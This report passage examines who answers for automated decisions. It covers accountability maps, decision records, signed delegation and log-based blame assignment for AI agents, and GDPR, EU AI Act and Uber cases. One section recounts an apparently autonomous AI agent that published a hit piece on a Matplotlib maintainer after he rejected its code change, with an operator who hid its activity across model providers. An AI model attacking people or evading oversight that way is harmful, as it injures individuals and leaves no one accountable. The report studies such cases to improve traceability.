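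One objection is that a single owner makes a convenient scapegoat. After the crash in Tempe, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues point out that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She was the last person who could have prevented the crash, but she did not control the design. The crash is a reason to choose someone other than the nearest operator as the owner, not to go without one.

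*Who Can Say No?* says that recording a name should stop decisions from disappearing into committees, without making one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* would go further and make each person answerable in proportion to their influence and control, so different people may answer for commissioning, maintaining, approving and using a system. That is fair when an employer or a court is deciding what consequences each person should face, but it doesn't help the mother find someone who will explain the whole decision. The agency therefore also needs an owner, who must be able to use the trace to show who made each choice.

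### What published methods map and leave out

None of the best-known methods covers everything in the agency's map.

| Method | What it maps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRO's role-level contract | Each person's duties at each stage | An owner for the final result |
| Porter and colleagues' framework | Who is responsible for what, and in which sense | Public law; duties to the people affected, except indirectly |
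| *What's my role?* | Tasks, resources and the links between them | Most affected people who have no task |
| Raji and colleagues' internal audit | Who contributed to developing a system | Reviewers and appeals for single decisions |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation's roles in managing AI risk | A named person for each output |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles and authority for managing AI | A named person for each output |

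The *Role-Level Accountability Contract* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is the closest to RACI. Each person is accountable for the system's outcome "at their particular role", and signed contracts can set the boundaries. CSIRO expects these contracts to make developers think about ethics, but warns that they can become complex and make staff reluctant to help outside their own role. That reluctance would be harmful at the benefits agency, where the error lay between two teams' duties. The known uses CSIRO lists are a government template for sharing data, a company's terms of service, a licence for medical software and an agreement for evaluating software. These show that organisations sign contracts about software, but not that a role-level contract has helped anyone find who was accountable for a wrong decision.

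Porter and colleagues analyse statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. An occurrence can be a consequence, or a decision, action or omission by a system or by people. The analyst draws the links as a diagram and adds the different senses of responsibility in turn, which can stop people in a meeting from confusing them. The method's drawbacks for a benefits agency are that it omits public law, which governs what public bodies may do, and that its main example is an imaginary collision between ships.

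*What's my role?* offers the best prompts for finding gaps, but its model of the Tempe crash leaves out the pedestrian because she had no task in operating the car. Its diabetes model includes the patient, who takes part in the consultation. A claimant whose benefit stops overnight has no task in the system, like the pedestrian, so an agency using this method would have to add the claimant deliberately. The only evidence that the method works comes from reviews by experts and colleagues and from the missing tasks that the team found in its own tool.

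Raji and colleagues divide an audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. During the mapping stage, the auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, which creates an internal record of individual accountability. They later assemble the documents into a history of the design, an idea borrowed from medical devices. This would help the agency learn who chose calendar months. Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two hypothetical projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that such audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

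The US standards agency NIST publishes its framework for voluntary use. *SCITUS* summarises the framework's accountability requirement as clearly assigning responsibility for a system's actions and being open about how the system works. The framework's "Map" function is for understanding a system's context and risks, and does not produce a map of accountable people.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to *B1 — Accountability Gaps*, it requires organisations to assign and document roles, responsibilities and authorities for AI management. An organisation might meet that requirement by appointing a director of AI and still have nobody accountable for a particular decision to stop a payment.

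The *AI Accountability Matrix* is less well known but closer to what a claimant needs, because it has spaces for named owners, their backups, the power to override an output, appeal steps and unresolved gaps. But it is a blank template, and its project offers no evidence from organisations that have used it. An agency could start with its headings, use Raji and colleagues' interviews to find the choices, and test the draft with the prompts from *What's my role?*.

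### Measuring how many decisions the map covers

A complete map can still be wrong about who can act. The agency can test it by drawing a random sample of decisions and checking whether each has an accountable person's name attached, whether that person held the role on the date of the decision, and whether they could have reversed it.

The figures below are an illustration and do not come from a real agency.

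| Test | Decisions that pass | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled decisions | 200 | 100% |
| A name is attached | 184 | 92% |
| That person held the role on the date | 150 | 75% |
| That person could have reversed the decision | 90 | 45% |

The map covers only 45 per cent of the agency's decisions, even though the agency could truthfully say that 92 per cent have a named person. With a random sample of 200, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 45 per cent figure is about 38 to 52 per cent.

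Each loss calls for a different remedy. Sixteen decisions have no named person, so the agency has to complete its list of outputs. Another 34 are assigned to someone who had left or not yet started, which points to poor handovers. The largest loss is the 60 decisions where the named person held the role but could not change the result. If these all have the same cause, such as a missing permission in the software, fixing it would raise coverage from 45 to 75 per cent without changing any of the names.

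The auditor should check the dates against staff records and use a trial case to test the power to reverse a decision. She should sample stopped and reduced payments separately from routine renewals, which could otherwise make up most of the sample. She can also check whether each person had the information and time to understand the decision, a test some of the 90 would probably fail.

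## What records must show to link an output to a person

An accountability map shows who should have checked the mother's claim and who must answer for the result, but not what happened when her payment stopped. At a tribunal, the agency would have to show which version of the software ran, what wage data it received, what it returned, who looked at the result, what they saw and what they changed. The agency can do that only if it kept a *decision record*, the stored evidence of one decision.

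*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system from records that come from it. Records about a system include contracts, risk assessments and staff manuals, many of which describe what should happen. Logs come from the system and show what did happen. An accountability map describes what should happen, so even an agency with an excellent map may be unable to show that anyone followed it.

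### A review that left no evidence

In 2026 the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ordered Uber to reinstate a driver it had removed from its platform. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) lists the ruling as number 1801 of that year. According to ACS Information Age, Uber received a complaint in January 2024 that the driver had touched a passenger without consent. It blocked his account, and he denied the allegation. Uber then let him drive again and told him it had conducted a review, but it showed the Commission no evidence of what the review involved.

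That review went in the driver's favour. Uber removed him 17 months later, after another complaint. It had warned him that riders had reported him for "multiple instances of discrimination". Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran found that Uber's notices were too vague for the driver to answer properly and that its investigation was inadequate. When he asked for details, Uber's chatbot sent him "nonsensical" replies.

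The Commission's main criticisms therefore concerned the later removal, but the missing evidence from 2024 matters to both the driver and riders. The driver could have used the record in his defence if Uber had investigated carefully and cleared him, but if an employee had simply accepted his denial, riders were relying on a minimal check. Uber says it sometimes avoids asking complainants for more detail because doing so could retraumatise them. That is a serious reason not to question a rider again, but Uber can still record who considered a complaint, what they read and why they let the driver return.

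HR Leader reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether Uber had received a letter the driver supplied. A log of everything each side submitted, with a receipt for the sender, could have settled the question.

### The fields of a decision record

If the benefits agency's software had held the mother's "not entitled" mark until a caseworker approved it on Monday morning, the record might look like this.

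| Field | Question it answers | Entry in the mother's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number and times | Which decision is this, and when did each step happen? | Marked Saturday 1 April, 2.10 a.m.; payment stopped Monday 3 April, 9.14 a.m. |
| System version | Which code, rules and limits ran? | Version 7.2, which adds up wages by calendar month |
| Inputs and their source | What did the system receive? | Wages dated 1 March and 31 March, from her employer |
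| Output | What did the system return? | "Not entitled" |
| Reviewer | Who looked, and what could she change? | A named caseworker, who could keep the payment running |
| Evidence displayed and opened | What did she see? | The line "income over limit"; she did not open the wage records |
| Action | What did she change? | Nothing |
| Reasons | Why did she agree? | Blank |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the result? | The head of child benefit on 3 April, by name |
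| Notice and challenge | What did the agency tell the mother, and what happened when she objected? | Letter sent 4 April; no entry for her phone call |

The software can fill in most of these fields, but the caseworker has to supply her reasons. The record should explicitly show when nobody reviewed a claim, because an empty reviewer field could also mean that someone reviewed it and nobody recorded the review.

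A version number is useful only if the agency keeps that version and can still run it. An expert could then rerun the mother's claim, get the same result, change the second wage date to 1 April and see the payment continue. That would show the tribunal what caused the error, even if everybody who wrote the software had left.

The record also needs a copy of the inputs from the time of the decision, because an employer may later correct a report and a performance score changes every week. In April 2026 the Fair Work Commission found that Uber Eats had unfairly and automatically deactivated a delivery driver, Umair Ayyub. According to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, the algorithm removed him even though he had cleared an 85 per cent target after his final warning. In a case like his, a stored copy of the score would show whether the software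 used an out-of-date figure or applied the wrong rule to a current one.

### Why a name and a time stamp do not prove a review

If the mother's record contained only the caseworker's name and the time, 9.14 a.m., it would prove only that somebody using the caseworker's login had clicked a button. It would be better evidence of a review if it also showed which documents the caseworker opened, how long she spent, what reasons she gave and how often she had overridden the system.

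Most of this evidence is better at ruling out a review than at proving one. If the caseworker never opened the wage records, she can't have compared the dates, but opening them doesn't prove that she read them. A 36-second visit is too short for a check that takes 12 minutes, but she may have spent part of a 12-minute visit on a phone call.

Written reasons are the best positive evidence that a person reviewed a decision, provided they contain something specific to the case. "Evidence considered" could go on any file, but "Two paydays in March; the second is April's pay" could come only from someone who had looked at the wages and understood them.

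How to interpret a reviewer's override history depends on how often the agency's results are wrong. Suppose 4 per cent are wrong, the errors occur independently and a careful reviewer would catch them all. The chance that she finds nothing to change in 100 claims is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, so a run of 100 approvals is suspicious. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 61 per cent and the same run is weak evidence. The agency therefore has to estimate its error rate from a separate sample before it accuses anyone of rubber-stamping.

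### Recording the whole process

A decision record would show that the software added up wages by calendar month, but not who chose that rule or why. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that accountability requires records of the whole process, from the first proposal for a system to the investigation of its results. They call a process with suitable records at each stage *reviewable*.

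The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the conduct of public bodies. Judges usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the result was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A court can examine most of this without understanding how a model works internally, if it can see which factors the designers chose, which data went in and what the official did with the output. For example, a record of the inputs to the Dutch tax office's risk model would have revealed its use of citizenship even if nobody could explain a particular score.

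Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. They designed this breakdown for machine learning, but its stages also suit the agency's simpler software.

| Stage | Steps | A record that would help in the mother's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | The agency's instructions on how to define a month's income |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Test results showing whether anyone tried an early payday |
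| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The decision record and the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints about paydays, and what the agency did about them |

Organisations often lack such records without having hidden anything. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *unwitting opacity* for cases where the people responsible never thought to write something down. For example, a programmer who decides how a system defines a month may not realise that a tribunal will later ask why they chose that definition. In other cases, a supplier refuses to share the information. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the outside company that owned the system protected it as intellectual property. An agency can avoid this by including a duty to disclose records in the contract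 before it buys a system.

Records can also contain too much. Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. The mother needs two dates and a total, while an engineer investigating the fault needs the code. Giving them both ten thousand pages of logs tells neither of them much, and some organisations do this deliberately. But partial records can direct suspicion to the wrong place. If the agency logged only the overnight batch, the technician who ran it would appear to be at fault.

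Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls a similar requirement *traceability*, which means being able to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Kroll derived software requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools available to meet them.

Engineering standards use the word "traceability" in several ways. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, quotes one definition under which each part of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper points out that tracing a part to its reason doesn't establish whether the reason is good. The agency might trace the calendar-month rule to a programmer, a contract and a date in 2009, and still need the head of child benefit to defend or change it.

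The trail must also cross between organisations, since the mother's wage dates came from her employer. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes how Singh, Cobbe and Norval developed *decision provenance* for this purpose, tracing a decision's inputs and later effects through every connected system. The audit, which examines a social network's recommendation system, adds that researchers have mostly described what people should be able to trace, without finding out where tracing fails in a large system in operation.

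### What record-keeping costs

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The researchers recruited participants online and relied on what they reported, so the survey is better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are.

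Nearly half of the respondents, 47, said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. The agency's log shows whether the caseworker had enough time for a review, but her manager can also use it to demand that she work faster. Once she knows that her manager is monitoring her timings, she may leave files open while she does something else, and the log will no longer show how long she spent on each review. The agency could reduce this risk by giving individual timings to auditors and keeping them out of staff appraisals.

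Privacy is harder to protect, because a useful record of the mother's claim contains her wages, her employer and details of her children, and somebody could misuse any extra copy. Deleting data can also cause problems. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British case in which the police deleted images of people whom a facial recognition system had not matched, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to check whether the system was fair. A reasonable rule would be for the agency to keep each record for as long as it can reopen the decision. Under Robodebt, the government asked people for payslips from five years earlier, and an agency that wants to do that should keep its own evidence for at least as long.

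Storage is a smaller problem for this kind of decision. If the agency handles 700 results a day for 250 working days a year and stores a megabyte per result, it needs 175 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Systems that log continuously can need much more. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

An organisation may also write its records to protect itself. The final Robodebt brief to the minister, for example, did not show that a manager had removed the word "averaging" from a draft. An organisation can guard against this by keeping earlier drafts and recording each correction as a new entry, with its author and date. It should also give a copy to an outside body, because an organisation that controls the only copy can change the corrections too.

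### Linking an AI agent's actions to a person

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, and it may start other agents to do parts of the work. If the benefits agency replaced its overnight batch with agents, one might plan the night's checks, another might fetch wage records and a third might stop payments. The mother could then learn from the log that the third agent stopped her benefit, but not who allowed it to do so.

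A US government security control deals with this problem in general terms. According to myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, which reproduces it, a system should be able to identify the entity on whose behalf someone or something carries out an action. *Signed delegation* is one way to do this. It relies on digital signatures, which a person or program makes with a secret key and anybody can check with a matching public one. At the agency it could work like this:

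1. The agency checks the identity of the head of child benefit and issues her a key.
2. She signs a permission for the planning agent. It may check April's claims and stop payments above the income limit, but may not raise debts, and the permission expires on 30 April.
3. The planning agent starts a payments agent and signs a narrower permission for it, attaching its own.
4. The payments agent signs its instruction to stop the mother's benefit and attaches both permissions.
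5. The payment system checks every signature, limit and expiry date before it acts.

An investigator can follow the same chain backwards from the stopped payment to the head of child benefit. If someone had altered a permission in the chain, the signature would no longer match.

The chain shows whose key authorised the work, but not that the person understood what the agents would do. If she signed a permission to "manage child benefit", the chain would identify her but reveal almost nothing about what she intended. And if nobody has checked who holds the original key, the chain ends at an anonymous account.

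Activity logs show how the agents used their permissions. They should contain the instructions each agent received, the model and version it ran on, the information it read, the tools it used, the messages it exchanged and anything a person said to it while it worked. In the mother's case, the permission record would show that the agent was allowed to stop her payment, and the log would show whether it had looked at the dates of her wages.

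### How Audita records messages and assigns causes

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (August 2026) proposed a system that combines signed records with a method for working out which agents caused a harm. The system is intended for teams of robots commanded by language models, where the manufacturer, the software supplier and the factory operator would all have reason to blame one another. The EU's AI Act requires event logging in high-risk systems, but Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs don't establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing.

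Under Audita, each message between agents includes its author, its content, its intended effect, a signature and references to the earlier messages it acts on. At regular intervals, the system calculates a short code from all the messages in the period, signs it and links it to the previous code. If someone changed or deleted a message, the code would no longer match the messages. The operator, supplier, insurer and regulator each hold a copy, so none of them can alter the history unnoticed.

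The analysis begins when someone defines the harm, such as "the payment stopped although the claimant was entitled to it". Audita first removes messages that had no effect, like an order to stop a payment that another agent had already stopped. It then looks for a smallest set of messages, X\*, that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, while holding another set, W\*, as it was. Each message in X\* receives a grade of

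1/(|X\*| + |W\*|)

where the bars mean the number of messages in the set. This adapts Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. If two agents each sent an order that was enough to stop the payment, changing one would have made no difference. X\* therefore contains both orders, W\* is empty, and each agent gets 1/2. An agent can also receive a grade for a message it should have sent and didn't. Finally, Audita reruns the events with the suspected messages changed, and reports a cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a set margin.

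Audita separately checks which duties each agent had and whether it breached them, because causing a harm isn't enough for a finding of fault. Du and Chen prove, under their assumptions, that an agent that kept to its duties can never be found culpable, whatever other agents do to implicate it. That is fair to the agent, but in the mother's case, an agent that added up wages by calendar month, as instructed, would have caused the harm without breaching any duty. The fault lies in the instruction, and Audita can find the person who wrote it only if the record includes that person and their duties. Findings of culpability depend heavily on those duties, and in one of Du and Chen's tests, changing only the standard of conduct while keeping the facts the same flipped the findings in 69.8 per cent of cases.

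### How well automated methods find the agent at fault

Du and Chen tested Audita on language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults in three sets of 480 cases. They scored each method by adding up the differences between the responsibility it assigned to each agent and the true value, so a perfect score is zero.

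| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Asking a language model to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The true values came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, which gives Audita an advantage. Under that theory, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of the 145 failures, so a method that names a single culprit was bound to do badly. Shapley values also had a lower error than Audita on the weakest of the three language models (0.041 against 0.111).

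A second test used a simulated factory with accidents modelled on 42 public records of robot incidents. Audita made no errors on any of the five types of accident. It identified no one as responsible in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas language models given the same accidents always identified someone, even though "none" was an allowed answer. Forged entries did not change Audita's findings. Perfect scores are less impressive in a simulator, because the researchers can find the right answer by rerunning every event exactly. In a real factory, message logs omit phone calls and shouted warnings, and many commercial language models give slightly different results each time they are run. Du and Chen acknowledge both limits, and also assume that nobody steals a key.

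Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failures by groups of agents, tests whether methods can identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original study identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Researchers have since trained models on planted faults and replayed failures with single steps changed, so these figures are only a baseline. The benchmark's correct answers may also be incomplete, because in 58.7 per cent of its cases another agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work said nothing while the decisive mistake happened.

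Even a perfect method for tracing a harmful output would identify only an agent and a step, such as "the payments agent, at step 12". To link that step to a person, the agency also needs a record of the permission that let the agent act, the history of its instructions and the accountability map. Without these, an investigator may know which agent caused the harm but not which person to ask about it.

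### The agent whose operator nobody could name

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) wrote at the time that the account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him.

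Nguyen and colleagues tested their list of unaccountability conditions on an incident in which no one could tell who ran the agent. They observe that the agent used an invented human identity and was the only actor anyone could identify.

Shambaugh tried to reconstruct events from public data on GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, though a person could still have sent it an instruction during that time.

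The operator came forward anonymously after six days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they usually answered the agent's questions about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". They had also switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh could not verify this account. In The Shamblog, he estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had pretended to be an agent.

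| Question | What Shambaugh had | What would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent? | An anonymous statement | A signed permission from someone whose identity a third party had checked |
| Did the operator order the attack? | The operator's denial and the pattern of activity | A tamper-evident log of the operator's messages |
| Who made the agent so combative? | A copy of its personality file | A dated history of changes to the file |

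The last question matters because the file contained the instruction "Don't stand down", and both the operator and the agent could edit it. The operator said they didn't know when that line had appeared. If the operator wrote it, the attack was a foreseeable result of their instructions, but if the agent added it, the operator's failure was to leave the agent unsupervised.

While Shambaugh was still looking for the agent's operator, he asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. The test is sensible, but it proves only that a person controls the agent, and they can pass it without giving a name.

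Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce both. One objection is that many people contribute to free software under pseudonyms, sometimes for their own safety. A platform could partly address this by checking an operator's identity privately, showing the public only that it had done so, and releasing the name if a court ordered it to. The platform would then hold a list of names that others might want to steal, and an operator could still avoid the check by having the agent publish its attacks on a website that didn't ask for identification.

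## Laws that require a human reviewer or a named person

An organisation can voluntarily keep an accountability map and careful decision records, but it can also decide that they cost too much. Laws can limit this choice by requiring the organisation to involve a human in a decision, name an individual who answers for it, or give the affected person a review.

An organisation can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the others. Requiring a clerk at the benefits agency to confirm every stopped payment doesn't make anyone answerable for the income rule. If the agency names its head of child benefit as accountable, the software can still stop payments overnight. If the mother has a right to a review, she gets one only if she asks, after her payment has stopped.

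| Rule | Who it binds | Main duty | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations handling personal data in the EU | Involve a human in significant decisions, with exceptions | May 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI | Human oversight and logs | 2 December 2027 for most uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
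| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms such as Uber | A human must decide to suspend or remove a worker | 2 December 2026, through national laws | Set by each country |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations under UK data protection law | Human review on request | February 2026 | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | A human makes the final decision in higher-impact cases | April 2020 for new systems | No fine |
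| Australia's AI policy | Most federal agencies | Name an accountable official | September 2024 | No fine |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI | April 2026 | The agency must stop using the system |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Health insurers | A medical director reviews each medical denial | July 2026 | The state insurance regulator's general powers |
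| UK Senior Managers Regime | Banks, insurers and other finance firms | Name a senior manager for each area | March 2016 for banks | Fines and bans for individuals |
| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | Banks, insurers and pension funds | Name accountable executives | March 2024 for banks, March 2025 for the rest | Disqualification and lost bonuses; fines for the firm |

### What Article 22 forbids

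Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The article covers any automated processing, whether by a twenty-year-old income rule or a language model. Stopping the mother's benefit would easily be significant enough.

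An organisation may let software decide alone under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has said that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

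A benefits agency would rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Article 22 might therefore let the software stop the mother's payment overnight, as long as she could get a person to reconsider the decision afterwards. There might also be no way to fine the agency, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined.

### When a score counts as a decision

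Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice considered this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and described its method only in broad terms. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

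The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the woman would have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank did not know how the score worked. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

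The court did not say how strongly the bank has to rely on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another asks such applicants for payslips and approves 40 of every 100. The first bank's score is plainly the decision, but the second bank has a good argument that its staff decide. A court needs to know how often reviewers override the score to tell the two banks apart, so the judgment gives an organisation that claims human involvement a reason to record overrides.

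In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the assessment, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how different data would have changed the result. The mother could then learn from her letter that she would have kept her benefit if her second payment had been dated 1 April.

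### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions under the GDPR. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaints came from 171 French drivers and the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022.

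During that time, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as those who appeared to have taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. The Dutch authority says that low ratings also led to automatic suspensions and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the Dutch authority did not have to judge whether a hurried human review was enough. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and it accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

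Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's claim that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. But according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Uber says it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Both reporters are paraphrasing Uber, so the discrepancy may come from their wording. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted in August that neither side had published the full decision and that an appeal would test the facts.

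Uber's denial does not cover the temporary suspensions, which it describes as usually brief. If the courts accept its account of the permanent removals, they will still have to decide whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. CNIL thinks it is, because a suspended driver cannot work through the platform at all. That argument is convincing for drivers who rely on each week's fares to pay their rent.

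Human involvement may not be enough to defend the permanent removals either. In a separate 2023 case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers the company had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure understates how many drivers were affected, since it covers one year out of several and leaves out drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, a number nobody has published. The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the legal maximum was about €1.78 billion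 and the fine was roughly 46 per cent of that maximum.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026. Even if the courts uphold the fine, none of it will go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation. Article 22 also does not require Uber to say which of its executives was accountable for the suspensions.

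The drivers should have more specific protection from December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. A human will have to make any decision to suspend or remove a worker's account. Workers will be able to request a review, and the platform will have two weeks to reply. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job.

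### The unfinished attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendment had not passed by late October 2026.

The proposal would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use by ruling out an argument the present wording allows, that an automated decision isn't necessary for a contract because an employee could have made it. PPC Land thinks the new text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is probably true of one argument in the case, but Uber would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary for its contracts, and drivers could still have demanded a human reviewer.

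Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have partly retreated. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that left out the weakening of Article 22. But a later draft, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026), returned to the subject in its preamble, which again describes Article 22 as a right but appears to keep the statement that a company may use software alone even if a human could decide. The preamble adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

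The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. That summary lists the Council's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, and the 2018 wording applies for now.

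### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decisions made with it. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, credit, a job or a place at a school. Five of its articles affect reviewers and accountable people.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | The system records events automatically in a log |
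| 14 | Supplier | People can understand the system, override its output and stop it |
| 17 | Supplier | A written framework sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | The people overseeing it have competence, training, authority and support; the organisation keeps the logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Organisation using the system | A person whom a decision harms can get an explanation of the system's part in it |

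Articles 14 and 26 together come close to requiring that reviewers have both authority and capacity. A supplier that sold the aged care tool without its override buttons would have trouble meeting Article 14, and an agency that gave its reviewers 36 seconds per claim would have trouble showing that it supported them, as Article 26 requires. Article 14 also requires the design to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require organisations to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

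The Act requires one kind of system, software that identifies people at a distance by their face or another physical feature, to keep a record of who checked its output. Article 14 forbids acting on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities from needing two. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the match. The Act has no such rule for benefits, so an agency could keep a complete log of why a model flagged the mother's claim without recording which caseworker approved the flag.

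The six-month retention period in Article 26 is also short. An agency might delete the logs before a tribunal hears the mother's appeal, although other laws may require it to keep its records longer.

Article 17 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of who is accountable for what, but it binds the supplier, so the benefits agency would not have to write down which of its managers answers for a stopped payment. Article 86 entitles the mother to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but gives her no right to have anyone change it.

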